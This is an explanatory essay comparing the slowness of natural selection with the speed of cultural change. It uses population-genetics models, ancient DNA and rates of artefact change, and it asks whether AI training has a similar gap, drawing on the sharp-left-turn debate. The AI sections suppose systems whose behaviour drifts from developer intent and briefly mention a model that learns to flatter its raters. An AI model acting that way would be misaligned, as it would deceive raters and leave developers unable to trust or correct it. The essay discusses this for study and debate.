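# The speed gap between natural selection and cultural change, and whether AI training has one like it

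## The argument and the terms it uses

A speed gap is a difference in rate between a fast process that changes behaviour or surroundings and a slow process that would otherwise keep behaviour on target. In the best-known candidate, natural selection shaped human appetites over many thousands of generations, while culture can change living conditions within one. Biologists and psychologists have long used this difference to explain why people often act against their own reproductive success. More recently, artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have debated whether AI training has a similar gap.

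The usual example is a taste for sugar. Sweetness in nature signals calories, and the anthropology magazine SAPIENS explains that a forager who could detect it could judge a plant with a quick taste before putting effort into gathering it. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes the appetite as a rule to eat sweet food immediately. The rule worked well while sugar was scarce, but it works badly in a supermarket, where sugar is plentiful. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point with ice cream in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any food available fifty thousand years ago, but our taste buds have not changed since then.

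Contraception is a clearer example than sugar because it affects reproduction directly. Eating too much sugar damages health, but diabetes and heart disease mostly kill people after they have had their children, so it may only slightly reduce how many descendants they have. For nearly all of human history, sexual desire produced children whether or not people intended to have them. A couple with reliable contraception can satisfy the same desire for decades without having children.

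### The human version

The explanation can be set out in four steps, three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection built drives that raised fitness in past environments.
2. Culture and learning then changed the environment.
3. Selection was too slow to readjust the drives.
4. Behaviour therefore departed from fitness.

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that children resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrate it with an ancestral human whose brain made dung smell delicious. Such a person would fall ill more often, find less food, attract fewer mates and leave fewer children than a neighbour who found dung disgusting. The children would tend to inherit their parents' reactions, so each generation would contain fewer dung-eaters, until none remained. The process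 involves no planning, and each round takes a generation.

Fitness is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations compared with that of others. The genes of a couple with three children become less common in a population where others raise five. Fitness also includes an organism's contribution through relatives, who carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that inclines a woman to help raise her sister's children can spread even if she has none herself. Health and long life matter only so far as they increase this contribution. Cosmides and Tooby note that a neural circuit that led mothers to risk death for their children could spread even though it shortened lives.

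A drive is an inborn source of reward or aversion, such as hunger, pain or sexual desire. Most everyday behaviour is not inborn. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander observes that evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out that he could satisfy it by opening a fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. Learned values are things people come to pursue for their own sake through experience or teaching, such as a profession, a religious vocation or a family of two rather than six. Many of these values come from culture, which is information that people acquire from others by imitation, teaching or records and that affects their behaviour.

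Premise 1 has to mean that selection built drives instead of a general aim of leaving descendants, though the argument does not state this. Someone who wanted descendants above all else, and could reason about how to get them, would not need new drives when the environment changed. They would give up ice cream and contraceptives. Humans plainly do not work this way, but that is a separate fact from the slowness of selection, and the argument about speed depends on both.

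The argument has a second gap, between premise 3 and the conclusion. A fast change in surroundings could leave the old drives serving fitness as well as before, or better. Farming transformed human life, yet Yudkowsky, a proponent of the AI form of the argument, places the break with fitness long after farming began. So a fast change is not enough, because the new environment must also be one in which the old drives lead behaviour away from fitness.

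Premise 3 is the claim about speed. Cosmides and Tooby estimate that even relatively simple changes to the brain take tens of thousands of years. They date agriculture to about 10,000 years ago and the industrial revolution to about 200, which leaves too few generations for selection to have fitted the mind to either. In an earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides argue that some delay is unavoidable however fast selection works, because an organism's genes are fixed at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in. Selection today can therefore shape the adaptations of future people but not of those now alive.

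### Evolutionary mismatch

Biologists call the result an evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that raised fitness in the environment where it evolved lowers it in a new one. Other species have mismatches too. Yong and colleagues report that male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles because the bottles exaggerate the colour, gloss and size of a female. Unlike the beetles, humans create most of their own mismatches. In *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) suspect that this is why mismatches may be unusually frequent in our species.

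Usage of "mismatch" varies, and medical researchers tend to apply it to harm to health, which is not the same as a loss of fitness. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (2016) says that scientists had mostly worked without a clear definition, and proposes that a mismatch exists when a change in the environment stops a trait from producing the effect that selection favoured it for. Contraception fits this definition well because people still feel sexual desire, but it does not lead to conception.

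Mismatch is also easy to allege, because almost any modern complaint can be blamed on the difference between modern life and the environment humans evolved in. Lea and colleagues set three tests. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the old one, or in the nearest living approximation to the old one. It should depend on an identifiable feature that differs between the two environments. Researchers should also be able to show the mechanism, in the body or the genes, by which that feature produces the condition. Heart disease does well on the first two tests, because it is rare among people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, and these people get five to ten times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. Genetic evidence for mismatch is much thinner, with only a handful of clear cases. In one of them, variants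 of the gene *APOL1* that protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, raise the risk of kidney disease among African Americans.

That shortage matters less for contraception than for disease, because no gene study is needed to explain how contraceptives prevent births. But it is a reason not to treat every modern habit as evidence for the argument.

### What changes in "value drift"

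Writers on both humans and AI sometimes call the outcome "value drift", a gradual change in what someone or something pursues. Applied to humans, the phrase can mean three different things. Genetic evolution might have changed the drives themselves. The drives might have stayed the same while their effects changed, as with sugar. Or people might have learned different values than their ancestors did, as when a society comes to admire small families.

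The four-step argument requires that inborn drives changed too little or not at all while their effects changed. Learned values can also shift, which can lower fitness even where every inborn drive still works as it used to. Evidence of a change in a drive's effects, in the drive itself or in learned values is weak evidence of the other two. For instance, a survey in which young adults want one child or none does not show that any drive has weakened.

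Values can change across generations without any individual's values drifting. The researcher Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that each brain starts learning afresh in the surroundings it is born into, so ancestral and modern humans are different "training runs" rather than the same people moved to a new setting. The descendants of a medieval peasant with nine children want only two because they grew up in different surroundings and learned different values.

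The same distinction applies to AI. A single system's goals may shift while it works, or a new system may turn out differently because it learned from different data. These are separate problems, and developers would look for them in different places.

### Training, weights and deployment

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights determine how the model behaves. Nobody writes them by hand, and inferring a model's goals from them is still difficult.

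Training sets a model's weights. Developers run the model on examples, score its output, and adjust the weights to improve the score. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, the score in the first and longest stage measures how well the model predicts the next piece of a text. Later stages reward answers that people or other programs rate highly, or solutions that pass an automatic check.

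Gradient descent is the standard method of adjustment. It works out, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would make the model's error larger or smaller, and by how much. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

A training update is one such adjustment of the weights. A training run consists of a great many updates, while natural selection has one round per generation.

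Deployment is the period in which a trained model does real work. Developers often keep the weights fixed during deployment, so training has stopped, at least until the next version. The system as a whole can still change, since it may store notes from earlier tasks, gain access to new tools, or take in text that other AI systems wrote. Continual learning is lasting change to the system during deployment, through either stored memory or weight updates.

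### The AI version

The same four steps, carried over to AI, run as follows:

1. Training builds dispositions into a model that lead it to do what its developers intend under the conditions of training.
2. Faster processes then change the system or its surroundings. Candidates are memory, tool use, learning in deployment, exchange between systems, and AI that helps to build its successors.
3. Training updates and developers' corrections come too slowly to readjust those dispositions.
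4. The system's behaviour therefore departs from what its developers intend.

The AI version of the argument replaces fitness with what developers intend, and this substitution matters. Selection has no intentions, and fitness is what it favours. The nearest equivalent in training would be the score, which can differ from what the developers wanted as early as the first update. A model that learned to flatter its raters because flattery scored well would be misaligned, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers intended, but a speed gap would not be the cause. The AI version is about a different failure, in which behaviour that was acceptable under training conditions becomes unacceptable because something changed faster than anyone could respond.

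Premise 3 also covers more than the corresponding premise about humans. Developers can inspect a system, foresee problems and restore an earlier version, with varying success, while natural selection can do none of these. The relevant quantity is therefore the correction interval, the time between successive occasions when developers examine a system and can change or restore it. A model may go months without a training update and still be under close control if its developers examine it every day and can withdraw it. Updates might also come quickly while nobody checks how they affect the system's goals.

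### Where the argument came from

The human version of the argument developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and the anthropologist Donald Symons were founding modern evolutionary psychology. They disagreed with colleagues who expected present behaviour to promote present fitness and looked for cases where it did. Tooby and Cosmides replied that current selection pressures cannot explain how a current organism is built. If its behaviour still promotes fitness, they argued, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways that matter. On this view, a failure to maximise fitness does not count against evolutionary theory, which also makes the view harder to refute. *The Evolutionary Misfit* (2025) traces a medical branch of the argument, which developed around the same time, to Randolph Nesse and George Williams, whose article *The Dawn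 of Darwinian Medicine* explained many human vulnerabilities to disease by the compromises and constraints of evolution.

Yudkowsky brought the idea to readers interested in AI with the 2007 essay on taste buds. The best-known form of the AI argument comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In it, Yudkowsky makes two claims about evolution that readers often treat as one. The first, which does not depend on speed, is that selection optimised humans for fitness without producing creatures that pursue fitness, so training a system hard on some objective need not produce a system that pursues that objective. The second is that technology, including contraception, arrived "in one very fast burst" relative to selection, and many of the conditions that had kept human behaviour in line with fitness failed together. Yudkowsky expects rapid gains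 in AI ability to break developers' safeguards in the same way.

The name "sharp left turn" comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares predicted a point at which an AI's abilities generalise widely but its alignment does not. The human precedent is that people became able to reason about genetic fitness but did not start eating or having sex for its sake, and even invented condoms. The main reason Soares gives is that many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers have in mind. Here too, speed is not the main reason.

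In a follow-up post, Soares discusses speed and comes closest to stating the AI version of premises 2 and 3 directly. He argues that human technological knowledge accumulated in culture rather than in genes, and that an AI's sudden gains might likewise come from somewhere other than gradient descent. Developers who planned to train away bad behaviour as it appeared might then be unable to do so easily or quickly.

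In a 2023 essay, Pope estimated that human culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, then argued against the analogy with AI training on the ground that AI developers do not train systems in the lopsided way that produced this gap. Others joined the debate over the following year, and some also questioned the human side of the comparison. Contributions included Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). Steven Byrnes, who reviews these exchanges in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), describes new technology as a change in people's options that people themselves created. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but is still mostly pessimistic.

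## How fast natural selection can follow a changing environment

Biologists can quantify premise 3, the claim that selection was too slow to readjust human drives. Whether it holds depends mostly on how long ago the environment changed. Under standard assumptions, selection has had enough time since the start of farming to move an ordinary trait almost all the way to a new favoured value, but far too little time to do so since the industrial revolution.

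### The breeder's equation

Animal and plant breeders predict the result of one round of selection with a short formula:

R = h² × S

- R, the response, is the change in the population's average trait from one generation to the next.
- S, the selection differential, is the average of the individuals who become parents minus the average of the whole population they came from.
- h², the heritability, is the genetic variance of the trait divided by its total variance. (The square is part of the symbol, so there is nothing to square.)

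Variance is a measure of spread, equal to the square of the standard deviation. A trait's total variance, which biologists call the phenotypic variance, includes differences that come from diet, illness and luck as well as from genes.

Suppose a flock of sheep averages 60 kg and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 65 kg. The 5 kg difference is called the selection differential. If heritability is 0.3, the next generation will average 61.5 kg under the same conditions. The other 3.5 kg of the parents' advantage came from things they could not pass on. If the sheep were genetically identical, heritability would be zero and no amount of selection would change their average weight.

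Natural selection works the same way, except that differences in survival and reproduction take the place of the farmer's choice.

### A target that moves

The breeder's equation covers one generation. To describe change over many generations, most theorists use a moving-optimum model, which *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) explains in detail. In this model, fitness is highest at one value of the trait, the optimum, and falls on both sides of it. The optimum moves by a fixed amount, k, every generation.

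A population that starts at the optimum is under almost no pressure to change at first. Once the optimum has moved a little, individuals on that side of the average leave slightly more offspring, and the average shifts by a small fraction of the gap. The optimum keeps moving, so the gap widens. But a wider gap gives individuals nearer the optimum a greater advantage, so the average shifts further each generation. Eventually it moves by k per generation, as fast as the optimum, and the gap settles at a constant size, called the lag.

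Bürger (1999), in *Evolution of Genetic Variability and the Advantage of Sex and Recombination*, gives the rule for each generation:

new average = old average + s × (optimum − old average)

s = genetic variance / (genetic variance + Vs)

Here s is the fraction of its lag behind the optimum that the population closes in one generation. Vs measures how weakly selection penalises deviation from the optimum, so when Vs is large, individuals far from the optimum do nearly as well as those at it. The lag stops growing when s × lag equals k, the distance the optimum moves each generation, so it settles at k/s.

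A trait measured in standard deviations has a phenotypic variance of 1. If, for example, its genetic variance is 0.3 and Vs is 20, then s is 0.3/20.3, or about 0.0148, and the population closes about 1.5% of the gap in each generation. The breeder's equation gives the same result. When the population is one standard deviation from the optimum, its parents differ from the average by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and their children inherit 30% of that difference.

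In the model, if the optimum moves by 0.01 standard deviations per generation, the population settles about 0.7 standard deviations behind it and its average fitness falls by about 1%. If the optimum moves ten times as fast, the population settles about 6.8 standard deviations behind and its average fitness falls by about two thirds.

The choice of Vs matters a great deal. Bürger treats 2 as extremely strong selection and 100 as very weak. With the other numbers unchanged, the results are:

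| Vs | Gap closed per generation | Lag if k = 0.01 | Lag if k = 0.1 | Generations to close half of a sudden gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 0.08 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 0.7 | 6.8 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 3.3 | 33 | 231 |

The last column shows what happens when the optimum jumps once and then stays put, which is closer to what happened when people acquired contraceptives or supermarkets. The population closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in each generation, so it moves quickly at first and then slows. With Vs at 20, it takes about 47 generations to close half the original gap, or nearly 1,400 years if a human generation lasts 29 years. In three generations, it closes about 4%.

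The same arithmetic applies to the dates Cosmides and Tooby use. The industrial revolution was about 200 years ago, or seven generations, which is enough time for selection to close about 10% of a gap. Farming began about 345 generations ago, enough to close 99%. On these assumptions, premise 3 holds easily for modern technology but fails for farming.

Cosmides and Tooby would answer that they mean changes to the design of the brain, which the model does not cover. The model describes how the average of a trait shifts in a population that already varies in that trait. If people vary in how strongly they crave sugar, for example, the average craving could weaken. A brain circuit that detects how many descendants a meal will add would require many new mutations, and the model does not estimate how long that would take.

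The model also holds genetic variance constant, which can make selection look slower than it is. As the optimum moves, rare variants become common and the variance rises. Kopp and Matuszewski report increases of up to fourfold in large populations. In the example above, a doubling would roughly halve the lag. But the increase takes many generations, so it helps little against a sudden change.

Single genes with large effects can make adaptation much faster. *Large-effect loci mediate rapid adaptation of salmon body size after river regulation* describes a Norwegian river where a change in water flow altered the best body size for salmon. It estimates that the fish reached the new optimum in about six generations, partly through two genes of large effect.

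### How much change a population can sustain

Biologists measure rates of evolution in haldanes. One haldane is a change of one phenotypic standard deviation per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that genetic change rarely exceeds 0.1 haldanes for more than a few generations.

The number of deaths or missed births that fast change involves limits how quickly a population can evolve. In the worked example, a population following an optimum at 0.1 haldanes loses about two thirds of its average fitness, so each couple would need more than six children for two to survive to adulthood. A species that cannot reproduce that fast shrinks, loses genetic variation as it does so, and falls further behind the optimum. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that such a population usually keeps plenty of variation until near the end. It dies out because every individual, including the best adapted, has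 low fitness.

Populations can evolve faster for a while, with heavy losses. During a drought, the average beak size in one population of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died. In the laboratory, breeders have sustained a rate of about 0.2 haldanes in fruit flies for 75 to 90 generations, according to *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (Pagel, Gardner and Meade, 2025). In such experiments, breeders typically remove 80 to 95% of the animals in each generation and then restore the population to its original size, which does not happen in nature.

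Field biologists quite often record rates of change above 0.1 haldanes over short periods. Some of that change is plasticity, where the same genes produce a different trait in different conditions. For example, people can grow taller than their grandparents because they ate better as children. Studies that control for such effects find lower rates.

The true limit may be well below 0.1 standard deviations per generation. Pagel and colleagues simulated 120,000 populations, with heritabilities, mutation rates and strengths of selection drawn from studies of real species, and moved the optimal trait value at a different speed for each. Only about 5% survived all 240,000 generations. The survivors typically changed by 0.03 standard deviations per generation. Correcting for their unusually high mutation rates lowered this to about 0.02. At 0.03, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 33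 generations, or nearly a thousand years in humans.

### Growing while badly adapted

The human population has grown about eightfold since 1800. If people's drives were badly suited to their surroundings, we might expect it to have fallen.

But evolution depends on relative fitness, which is how many surviving offspring people with certain genes have compared with people with different genes. Whether a population grows or shrinks, and so whether it survives, depends on absolute fitness, the average number of surviving offspring. If a new vaccine doubles the number of surviving children in every family, the next generation is twice as large as it would have been without the vaccine, but the proportions of each gene are the same. If a famine halves the number of surviving children in every family, the population shrinks and the proportions again stay the same.

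Brady, Bolnick and colleagues (2019), in *Causes of maladaptation*, distinguish two meanings of "badly adapted". A population is absolutely maladapted if its members do not replace themselves, and relatively maladapted if they would do better with a different trait value. Relative maladaptation seems to be common. Brady and colleagues cite a calculation that populations were at least one standard deviation from the estimated optimum in 64% of the cases examined.

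Birds in a warming climate provide a test of the constant lag. Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, combined long-term studies of 17 species, nearly all of them birds. Events such as egg-laying had moved earlier as spring temperatures rose. Selection still favoured individuals that were earlier than average, and its strength had not changed over the years, as expected if the birds were following the optimum at a constant lag. For 9 of 13 species the lag could be large enough to cause eventual decline, but only if selection on timing is weak. The data could not separate genetic change from plasticity, so they support the pattern the model predicts more than its mechanism.

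Human population growth is therefore no evidence that old drives still serve fitness well. Cheap food and medicine can raise the average number of surviving children even when people behave very differently from how they would need to behave to leave the most descendants. A general fall in births is equally weak evidence that drives lag behind the environment, because it could come from a change that affects everyone alike.

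### Lactase persistence

The best-known case of recent human evolution began with a cultural change, when people started keeping herds. Young mammals digest the sugar in milk with an enzyme called lactase, and most stop producing much of it after weaning. In some people it stays active for life, a trait called lactase persistence. *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance* reports that nearly 35% of people worldwide have the trait. Herding gave adults who could digest milk an extra source of food, which may have mattered most when other food ran short.

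Geneticists express the strength of selection on a variant as a selection coefficient. A coefficient of 1% means roughly that people with two copies of the variant have 1% more surviving children than people with none. Published estimates for the European lactase variant range from under 2% to more than 10%, depending on the data and the period. At a coefficient of about 6%, a variant spreads from 1% to 50% of gene copies in 150 generations, or a little over 4,000 years.

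*Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* reports that the variant was absent from Europe until herders from the steppe arrived in the Bronze Age, and places its rapid rise in the historical period. The timing is not settled. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, infer that selection was strong until about 100 generations ago (nearly 3,000 years), then declined to little or none today. On either account, selection acted on the variant long after Europeans had begun to use milk, so a new cultural practice did not bring an immediate genetic response.

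A variant can also become common without selection when its carriers migrate. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* finds that in South Asia, ancestry from steppe herders explains almost all the differences between groups in how common the lactase persistence variant is, although it also reports signs of selection among pastoralists there.

Lactase persistence shows that human evolution did not stop in the Stone Age. It is also close to the best case for fast selection, because one small change in DNA keeps an existing enzyme switched on. Even so, three generations at a selection coefficient of 6% would raise a variant from 10% of gene copies to just under 11%.

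### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Until recently, geneticists had only a few dozen examples like lactase. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) added hundreds in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern ones. Migration and chance also change how common a variant is, so the researchers first predicted which variants each person would carry from that person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If it did, the variant had been rising or falling steadily in a way that ancestry could not explain.

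The study found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly pushed a variant in one direction, and estimated that the true number exceeds 3,800. The median selection coefficient among the 479 was 0.86%. At that strength, a variant that starts at 10% of gene copies reaches 10.1% after three generations and about a third after 10,000 years.

Some of the changes were much faster, and a few reversed. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, rose from almost zero to about 20% of gene copies in the last 4,000 years. A variant that makes tuberculosis much more likely rose to about 9% by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases became common. The coeliac variant is now a burden to many of its carriers, but selection spread it well after people in the region had taken up farming, probably because it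 protected them against some infection. It therefore doesn't fit the usual account of mismatch, in which Stone Age genes are poorly suited to modern life.

The count of 479 is uncertain. Colbran and colleagues looked for selection in 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals, 24 of them in Europe and none in Africa or South Asia. They attribute most of the difference between their count and others to differences in the threshold for a signal. Their own method would miss about half of the European variants with a selection coefficient of 2%, and a larger share elsewhere. They think it likely that many more variants were under weak selection, but consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify them. Both teams agree that selection has rarely made a new variant universal. Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2% of all change in variant frequencies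 to steady selection in one direction.

Drives such as hunger probably depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so evidence on such traits matters more here than evidence on single genes. Researchers study these traits with polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many variants to predict a trait. Akbari and colleagues found that several scores had changed by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years. Scores that today predict body fat and schizophrenia fell, while those that predict household income and intelligence test results rose.

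These scores come from people in industrial societies. Bronze Age people had no household income in the modern sense and took no intelligence tests, so selection must have acted on something else that the same variants affected. The pressures also changed over time. Most of the change in the income and intelligence scores happened more than 2,000 years ago. The score for years of schooling rose over the longer period, but selection has lowered it in Iceland over the past century.

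One standard deviation in 10,000 years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. This is a thirtieth of the 0.1 haldane limit and a tenth of the rate that Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable, although the comparison is loose because a score captures only part of a trait's variation. Selection on these traits was therefore slow, and apparently could have been faster. The favoured values may have changed only a little, moved back and forth, or made little difference to how many children people had.

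Body fat is the closest of these traits to the sweet tooth example. Akbari and colleagues suggest that a tendency to store fat helped foragers through lean periods and became a disadvantage once people produced their own food. If so, selection had been correcting this mismatch for thousands of years before supermarkets. Colbran and colleagues found a similar signal for body mass index in Europe, but could not rule out that differences in ancestry had produced it. A score for body fat also doesn't show whether the variants reduce appetite or change what the body does with food. Taken at face value, the score fell by 1.04 standard deviations in 10,000 years. At that rate, it would have fallen by about 0.02 standard deviations in the seven generations since the industrial revolution.

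## How fast culture and learning change

Since the industrial revolution, natural selection has had time to make only small adjustments to human traits. Over the same period, much of humanity moved from farms to cities and acquired refrigerators, supermarkets and contraceptives. Culture clearly changed faster, but published estimates of the gap range from no difference to a factor of 100,000, mostly because they compare different things.

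### Why culture can outrun genes

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) gives two main reasons to expect cultural change to be faster than biological evolution. One is that people deliberately change what they pass on, whereas mutations arise whether or not they would help. For example, a potter whose pots keep cracking can try a thicker wall, keep it if it works, and teach the new design to an apprentice.

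Culture also spreads by more routes than genes do. Genes pass only from parents to children, so each step in a useful variant's spread takes a generation. People learn from teachers, neighbours and friends of their own age as well as from parents, and they keep learning all their lives. A new way of preserving fish can reach a whole village in one season, including people too old to have more children. Perreault compares this spread to an epidemic.

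Some animals learn from each other too. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes minnows that learn from other minnows to recognise predators, and grouse that learn mating preferences from other grouse. Such habits can spread among unrelated animals in much less than a generation.

But culture can also stay the same for a long time. Hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept using small stone blades called microliths for at least 3,000 years, and Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700. People tend to copy the majority, and they often punish anyone who breaks a group's norms. Habits learned from parents can be very stable, while those that spread among peers change easily. According to *Schrödinger's What is Life?*, farming and cities took thousands of years to spread, while new electronic gadgets take months. Culture therefore has no single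 speed to compare with the speed of selection.

### Rates of change in artefacts

The physicist Freeman Dyson writes in *Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2019) that cultural evolution can be a thousand times faster than biological evolution. He mentions two periods that fit this figure. Our species took about 200,000 years to evolve from its origin in Africa to today, and farmers took about 200 years to become city-dwellers. But these are very different changes, and the ratio depends on which changes are compared. Under strong selection, the genetic variant for digesting milk could have become common in about 4,000 years, which is only about 20 times as long as the move to the cities took.

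It is fairer to measure the same sort of change in the same units. Perreault collected 573 rates of change from archaeological studies of things like the thickness of pots, the length of arrowheads and the diameter of clay pipe stems. The comparison set was 503 published rates for the bodies of wild and fossil animals. Perreault expressed all of them in darwins. A trait changes at one darwin if it grows or shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.718, in a million years:

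rate in darwins = |ln(later average) − ln(earlier average)| / time in millions of years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the vertical bars mean the direction of change is ignored. If the average pot wall in a region thickens from 6.0 to 6.3 mm in a century, the rate is about 490 darwins. Because the formula uses logarithms, a 5% change counts the same for a small pot as for a large animal. Haldanes would have been hard to use here because they require standard deviations, which archaeologists often don't report, and a generation length, which is unknown for pots.

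Perreault then fitted a line to each set of rates to estimate the typical rate over any interval. Over one year, artefacts changed at 21,989 darwins and animals at 14,707, so culture changed about 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the rates were 348.5 and 60.85 darwins, so culture changed about 5.7 times as fast. At these rates, a typical artefact measurement changed by about 2% in a year and 42% in 1,000 years, while a typical animal measurement changed by about 1.5% and 6%.

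These ratios are much smaller than a thousand, but the sample has gaps that probably make culture look slower than it is. When the pottery at a site changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the residents adopted a new style or new people moved in, so the fastest changes may be missing from the sample. Perreault also warns that the results may not apply to social norms, political institutions or information technology.

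### Why measured rates fall over longer intervals

In Perreault's data, the typical rate of change is lower when measured over 1,000 years than over one year, by a factor of 63 for artefacts and 242 for animals. Biologists had known about this pattern in animals for decades. It means that a rate measured over ten years cannot fairly be compared with one measured over ten thousand.

Part of the explanation is that change often reverses. If finches' beaks grow during a drought and shrink again after the rains return, a biologist who measures them before and after the drought will record fast evolution, while one who measures them a century apart may record almost none. Traits also run into limits. Pots can get thicker for a while, but not indefinitely. *Fluctuating selection* reports that the total amount of change in living things is nearly the same however long the interval, and takes this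 as a sign that selection holds most traits close to an optimum that moves very slowly.

Measurement error produces the same pattern even when nothing has changed. Suppose pots in a region stay the same, but two samples differ by 2% in average thickness by chance. If the samples are a year apart, the apparent rate is about 20,000 darwins. If they are 1,000 years apart, it is about 20, because the researcher divides the same error by 1,000 times as many years.

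O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, argue that error of this kind explains most of the pattern in biology. In several datasets, they randomly shuffled the recorded amounts of change among the time intervals and recalculated the rates. Shuffling removes any real connection between time and change, yet the rates still fell steeply as the intervals grew. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a model fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, while models fitted to shuffled data explained 85.6% on average.

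O'Meara and Beaulieu did not study artefacts, but their argument weakens Perreault's one-year comparison. A typical one-year change is only about 2%, and sampling error could account for most of that. The 1,000-year comparison is more reliable. If error explained all the measured change, both sets of rates would have fallen a thousandfold between one year and 1,000 years, and neither did. Real change therefore accumulated in both, with more in the artefacts.

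### Songs, cars and moths

A 2020 study by Lambert, Leroi and colleagues found no general difference between how fast modern culture and animal populations change. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the team analysed 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. They tracked scores of traits, such as loud guitars in the songs, engine power in the cars and "grief and sorrow" as a topic in the novels. Most of the cultural traits changed at about the same pace as traits in Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail.

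Musical fashions come and go quickly, but Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist on the team, argues that they mostly fluctuate around a slowly moving average. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of favour, sounds fresh again some years later, and returns to the charts. Leroi suggests this is because audiences like moderate novelty, which keeps producers from straying too far from the familiar.

The choice of animals and cultural products affects the comparison. Biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see them evolve within decades, so the animals are close to the fastest-evolving known in the wild. The team had no data on computers or mobile phones. Leroi told Inside Science (*Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?*, 2020) that computers would almost certainly evolve very fast compared with living things.

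Perreault objected that the animals in the study have a new generation about once a year. A moth population goes through twenty or more rounds of selection in one human generation. Perreault thought the relevant comparison was with an animal that lives as long as we do. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural products changes faster than human biology, but defended the study's comparison because songs have short generations too. If the "offspring" of a song are the later songs it inspires, a generation of pop music also lasts about a year.

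Leroi's comparison suits the question of whether culture evolves the way organisms do. Perreault's comparison is the right one for the speed gap, because human drives can only evolve at the pace of human generations.

Perreault had already made this adjustment in 2012 by leaving out the fossils and recalculating every rate as change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years. The fitted values imply that culture changed about 35 times faster over one year and about 42 times faster over 1,000 years. These ratios are higher than the earlier ones mostly because the animals had short lives. The calculation assumes that a long-lived species would change about as much in each generation as a short-lived one, which nobody can check directly for humans.

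### The spread of humans across the planet

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) compares results rather than rates. Humans have spread across about 51 million square miles of land in roughly 300,000 years as a species. Perreault asked how much evolution other mammals needed to occupy as much land.

Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* explains the method. Perreault compiled range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. Groups with larger ranges tend to be older, contain more species and vary more in body size. Perreault used these relationships to estimate the traits of a typical mammal group that covered as much land as humans do. Such a group would be about 88 million years old. It would also have split into some 2,200 species, according to Scientific American's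 *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Dividing 88 million by 300,000 gives a ratio of about 300.

Perreault attributes the difference to culture. People who moved into the Arctic adapted with clothing, shelter and hunting methods, without waiting for their bodies to change. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, agrees that culture was probably important but told Scientific American that cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these could also be responsible. The age of a mammal group is also a loose guide to how long adaptation takes, since an old group may cover a lot of land partly because it has had more time to spread.

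Humans reached most of this range as foragers, long before contraception or supermarkets. Culture already changed people's behaviour much faster than natural selection did, and it helped them survive and have children in places where they otherwise could not have lived. The speed gap therefore existed long before human behaviour departed very far from what favours survival and reproduction.

### Pope's estimate

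The largest figure comes from Quintin Pope's essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which counts steps of learning. Pope treats each moment of learning in a brain as a small update and compares the number of updates with the number of rounds of selection. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A brain makes two updates per second.
2. A generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation.
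3. Selection makes one update in the same time.
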